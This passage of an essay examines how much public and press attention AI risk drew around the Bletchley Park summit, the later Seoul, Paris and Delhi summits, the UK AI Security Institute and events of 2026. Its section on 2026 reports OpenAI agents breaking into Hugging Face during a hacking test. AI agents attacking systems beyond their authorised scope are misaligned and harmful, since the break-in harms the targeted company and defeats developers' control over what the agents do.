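Savanta also asked whether people had read, seen or heard anything in the past six months about how data was being used. The share who said yes fell from 48 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2024. Of those who said yes, 52 percent could not remember what the story was about, up from 36 percent. The stories people did remember were mostly recent or had recently returned to the news. One was a data breach at the Police Service of Northern Ireland, which happened in August 2023 but made headlines again in May 2024, when a regulator announced a fine. The question was about data, and AI stories may be more memorable, but such quick forgetting suggests that few people were still thinking about a two-day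 meeting from the previous autumn.

Other British surveys describe public opinion but were carried out too late to link it to the summit. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* drew on interviews from 25 October to 24 November 2024 and covered particular uses, such as policing, welfare assessments and predicting cancer, which were not the summit's main concerns. Ipsos interviewed UK residents aged 16 and over for *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) from 30 May to 4 June 2025, nineteen months after Bletchley Park.

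The Existential Risk Observatory, which held talks on the eve of the summit, had measured awareness of extinction risk more directly, though only in the United States and only before the summit. It asked people on the online platform Prolific to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023, an increase of 78 percent (the Observatory's summary gives 178). The second round had 350 participants, so only about 43 people mentioned AI, and volunteers on Prolific are not a representative sample of Americans. Still, the rise is consistent with the British results, and the Observatory likewise suggests that coverage after ChatGPT's release caused it.

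The Observatory also tested the effect of a single news item. Participants read an article or watched a video about the risk and then answered the same question again. Depending on the item, about 30 to 52 percent of them showed greater awareness, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects. The summit exposed many people to such stories within a few days, so it may well have made some of them more worried that week, but it is unknown how much of this worry remained by Christmas.

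### Whether people searched for extinction or regulation

A 2025 study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which tested messages about AI risk, also examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The study found that the Bletchley Park summit had "little effect" on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

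The finding about extinction is the more reliable of the two, because one chart shows "AI extinction" alone, so a more popular term could not have flattened its line. But the choice of term favours the May statement over the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't contain the word "extinction". Someone who had heard about the summit would more likely have searched for "AI summit" or for Musk and Sunak. The data are also worldwide, so searches from elsewhere could hide a rise in Britain.

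The only chart that shows searches for "AI regulation" also shows searches for "AI suicide", which rose so sharply in August 2025 that, on the chart's scale, even a tripling of "AI regulation" searches in November 2023 might look like a flat line. The chart is good evidence that the summit prompted far fewer people to search than Raine's death did, but much weaker evidence that the summit had no effect.

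Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Other research supports all three tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has tested directly whether they explain reactions to AI. A simpler explanation is that people saw little reason to look anything up. A parent who reads about Raine may want to know whether a child's chatbot is safe, but news that 28 countries have signed a declaration gives readers nothing comparable to check.

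Their message test gives the psychological account some support. In October 2025 they showed their American respondents sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which the delegates had also discussed at Bletchley Park, fell in between. The test only ranks messages against one another, so people may still care about extinction even though other subjects move them more.

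AI can alarm most people and still matter little in politics, because people don't always give priority to the things that concern them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. By then AI had received two and a half years of heavy coverage, which on McCombs and Shaw's theory should have pushed it up the list. Perhaps it did for a few days in 2023, or perhaps AI never took up enough of the news as a whole. The low ranking supports the case Trippenbach and his co-authors want to make, but they say earlier surveys found the same.

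### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The later summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi are a rough test of how much attention a meeting of governments and AI companies could attract without the circumstances of 2023. If the format alone were enough, they should have produced peaks as large as Bletchley Park's.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Safety was still the main theme, but the hosts added innovation and inclusion. National leaders met by video, which left fewer opportunities for photographs. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, so the event lacked the story that had driven much of the coverage in November. Governments agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network. On the second day, Rishi Sunak called a general election, which probably did more than anything else to keep the summit off British front pages.

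News about OpenAI also competed with the summit for attention again. Nerlich noted that, as she was writing about Seoul, the company was in the news for its dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had complained that one of its chatbot's voices sounded like hers. Nerlich also quoted the Guardian's Alex Hern, who reported from the summit that "the hot AI summer is upon us". The British press was evidently still interested in AI, but the summit was only one of many stories it was covering.

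Nerlich expected the third summit in France that autumn, but it took place in February 2025. The French government called it the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment, jobs and AI for the public good. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not about safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration, although China and dozens of other countries did. Their refusal made news, as the United States and China signing the same text had at Bletchley Park, but people who read about it learned more about diplomacy than about risks from AI.

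India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and its theme was what AI could do for economic and social development. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected the idea of global governance for AI. By then little was left of the British plan for regular meetings about the dangers of the most advanced models.

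No published count of articles covers all four summits by the same method. Trippenbach and colleagues examined search data that include the dates of the Seoul and Paris summits, and they mention no peak in searches for "AI extinction" at either. This is weak evidence that attention fell, because extinction was even less prominent at those meetings than at Bletchley Park, and the data end before the Delhi summit.

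Even good counts of news reports would be hard to compare. Only the Bletchley Park meeting had "Safety" in its official name, so a search for "AI safety" would probably find a smaller share of the reports on the later summits. Much of the coverage of a Paris summit is in French and some of the coverage of a Delhi summit is in Hindi, and the usual databases of English-language news would miss both. American reporters also had a vice president to follow in London and Paris but not in Seoul.

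By the later summits, the wave of interest was older, the theme was different, and the format was no longer new. If Seoul drew a third of Bletchley Park's coverage, for example, that could mean that interest in AI had faded, that second summits are less newsworthy than first ones, or that an election had drawn political reporters away. Separating these causes would require a summit with the same theme and format in a year without a wave of interest, or a different scheduled event at the height of one. Comparing the four summits can't separate them, because no two are alike in these respects. Large peaks in Seoul, Paris and Delhi would at most have suggested that the format attracts coverage by itself, and nothing published so far points to such peaks.

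### The institute and the scientific report

The British AI Safety Institute was one of two products of the summit that stayed in the news after the coverage had died down. It grew out of the government's taskforce on advanced models. Its first leader was Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a rash pursuit of artificial general intelligence, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes in its history of British AI policy. In May 2024 the institute set up a branch in Silicon Valley. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government kept the institute's initials but renamed it the AI Security Institute to put more weight on crime and national security.

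By September 2026 the institute was the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced AI, according to a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint. Its annual budget was about £66 million, and it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart got $10 million a year. The institute had received early access to Mythos, which Anthropic at first released only to a restricted group because of the model's hacking abilities. But it relied on the companies' consent, as it had in 2023, and could not stop a release. The columnist wanted the institute to have that power, so she had reason to present it as competent and underused.

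The institute grew while the public showed little interest in AI regulation. This fits the last stage of Downs's model, in which institutions founded at the height of public concern outlive it. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that policy depends mainly on elites and institutions when the public doesn't care much about an issue. They present this as a problem because technology companies have more influence than campaigners. In Britain, however, it seems to have partly helped the institute, because a testing body with a budget and staff didn't need voters to remember the summit.

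The other lasting product was the scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, that governments had agreed to support on the second day. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared at the time of the Seoul summit. One of its forewords calls it a "key outcome" of Bletchley Park and proof of the "Bletchley Effect", the power of bringing brilliant minds together. That is how a host would describe it, but the report did keep the summit in the news longer than the Declaration could have, because each new edition was a fresh occasion for a story. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before Delhi. Reporters writing previews therefore had a document on the risks even when the hosts preferred to talk about investment.

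Nerlich distinguishes "AI Safety with a big S", which politicians talk about at summits, from safety with a small s, the detailed and mostly invisible work of trying to make systems safe. The institute and the report belong to both, because their staff do the technical work and ministers can point to them at summits. Between summits they mostly made news when they had a result to publish, and this coverage was steadier than a summit peak but much smaller.

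### The attention of 2026

In the second half of 2026 AI risk returned to the headlines without a summit. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates such systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. That month OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported, and in September it announced a broader pause after another incident. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Mint column, published during these events, judged that his warning had shaken public confidence.

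Newsrooms could not plan for any of this in advance, so the attention was more like that during the OpenAI crisis of 2023 than that around the summit. The stories were also closer to the summit's subject than anything that happened there. In 2026 reporters could describe what a company's agents had done, to whom and on which days, whereas the British government had to describe loss of control as a hypothetical possibility in 2023.

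No count shows whether the press wrote more about AI risk in these months than in November 2023, and the baseline for AI coverage had surely changed in the meantime. But a summit produces stories for only a few days, while each incident in 2026 led to an investigation, a pause or a resignation that was itself news weeks later. On Downs's account, the 2026 coverage could be one of the "spasmodic recurrences" that follow an issue's decline, or the start of a new cycle prompted by a more concrete alarm.

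Politicians in Washington were less receptive than in 2023. According to Mint, President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and dismissed calls for a slowdown, while the heads of the AI companies asked for government help. That left an opening for Britain, and King Charles was the first to use it. In September the king, who had sent a video message to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, hosted executives from leading AI companies at Dumfries House, a country house near Glasgow.

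A second gathering followed in November, the Associated Press reported. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from Europe and the United States, published ten non-binding principles that had come out of the first meeting. The principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans always to stay in control. They also mention "potential existential risks". The 28 governments at Bletchley Park had kept that phrase out of their Declaration, but a charity can use plainer language.

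Some of what had helped Sunak attract attention also helped the king. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that coming to Buckingham Palace had a certain cachet, much as coming to the home of the codebreakers had. He also argued that Britain has a voice because it isn't the United States or China, which had been part of the case for a British summit in 2023. The king's meetings were also scheduled events, but this time the incidents came first, and an executive who arrived at Dumfries House in September had already spent weeks answering questions about agents that broke into other companies.

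In the week of the November gathering, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and might escape human control. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wanted to use the year to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

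This plan is more ambitious than Sunak's. The Bletchley Declaration asked governments for a statement of concern, whereas ratification suggests binding commitments. Britain also can't leave out a country that objects, because the G20's membership is fixed. But Burnham has a year to prepare, more than twice as long as Sunak had, and newsrooms already know when and where the summit will take place. Reporters will come to Manchester whatever is on the agenda, because the leaders of the largest economies will be there. If coverage of AI rises that week, the G20's effect will have to be separated from that of other causes.
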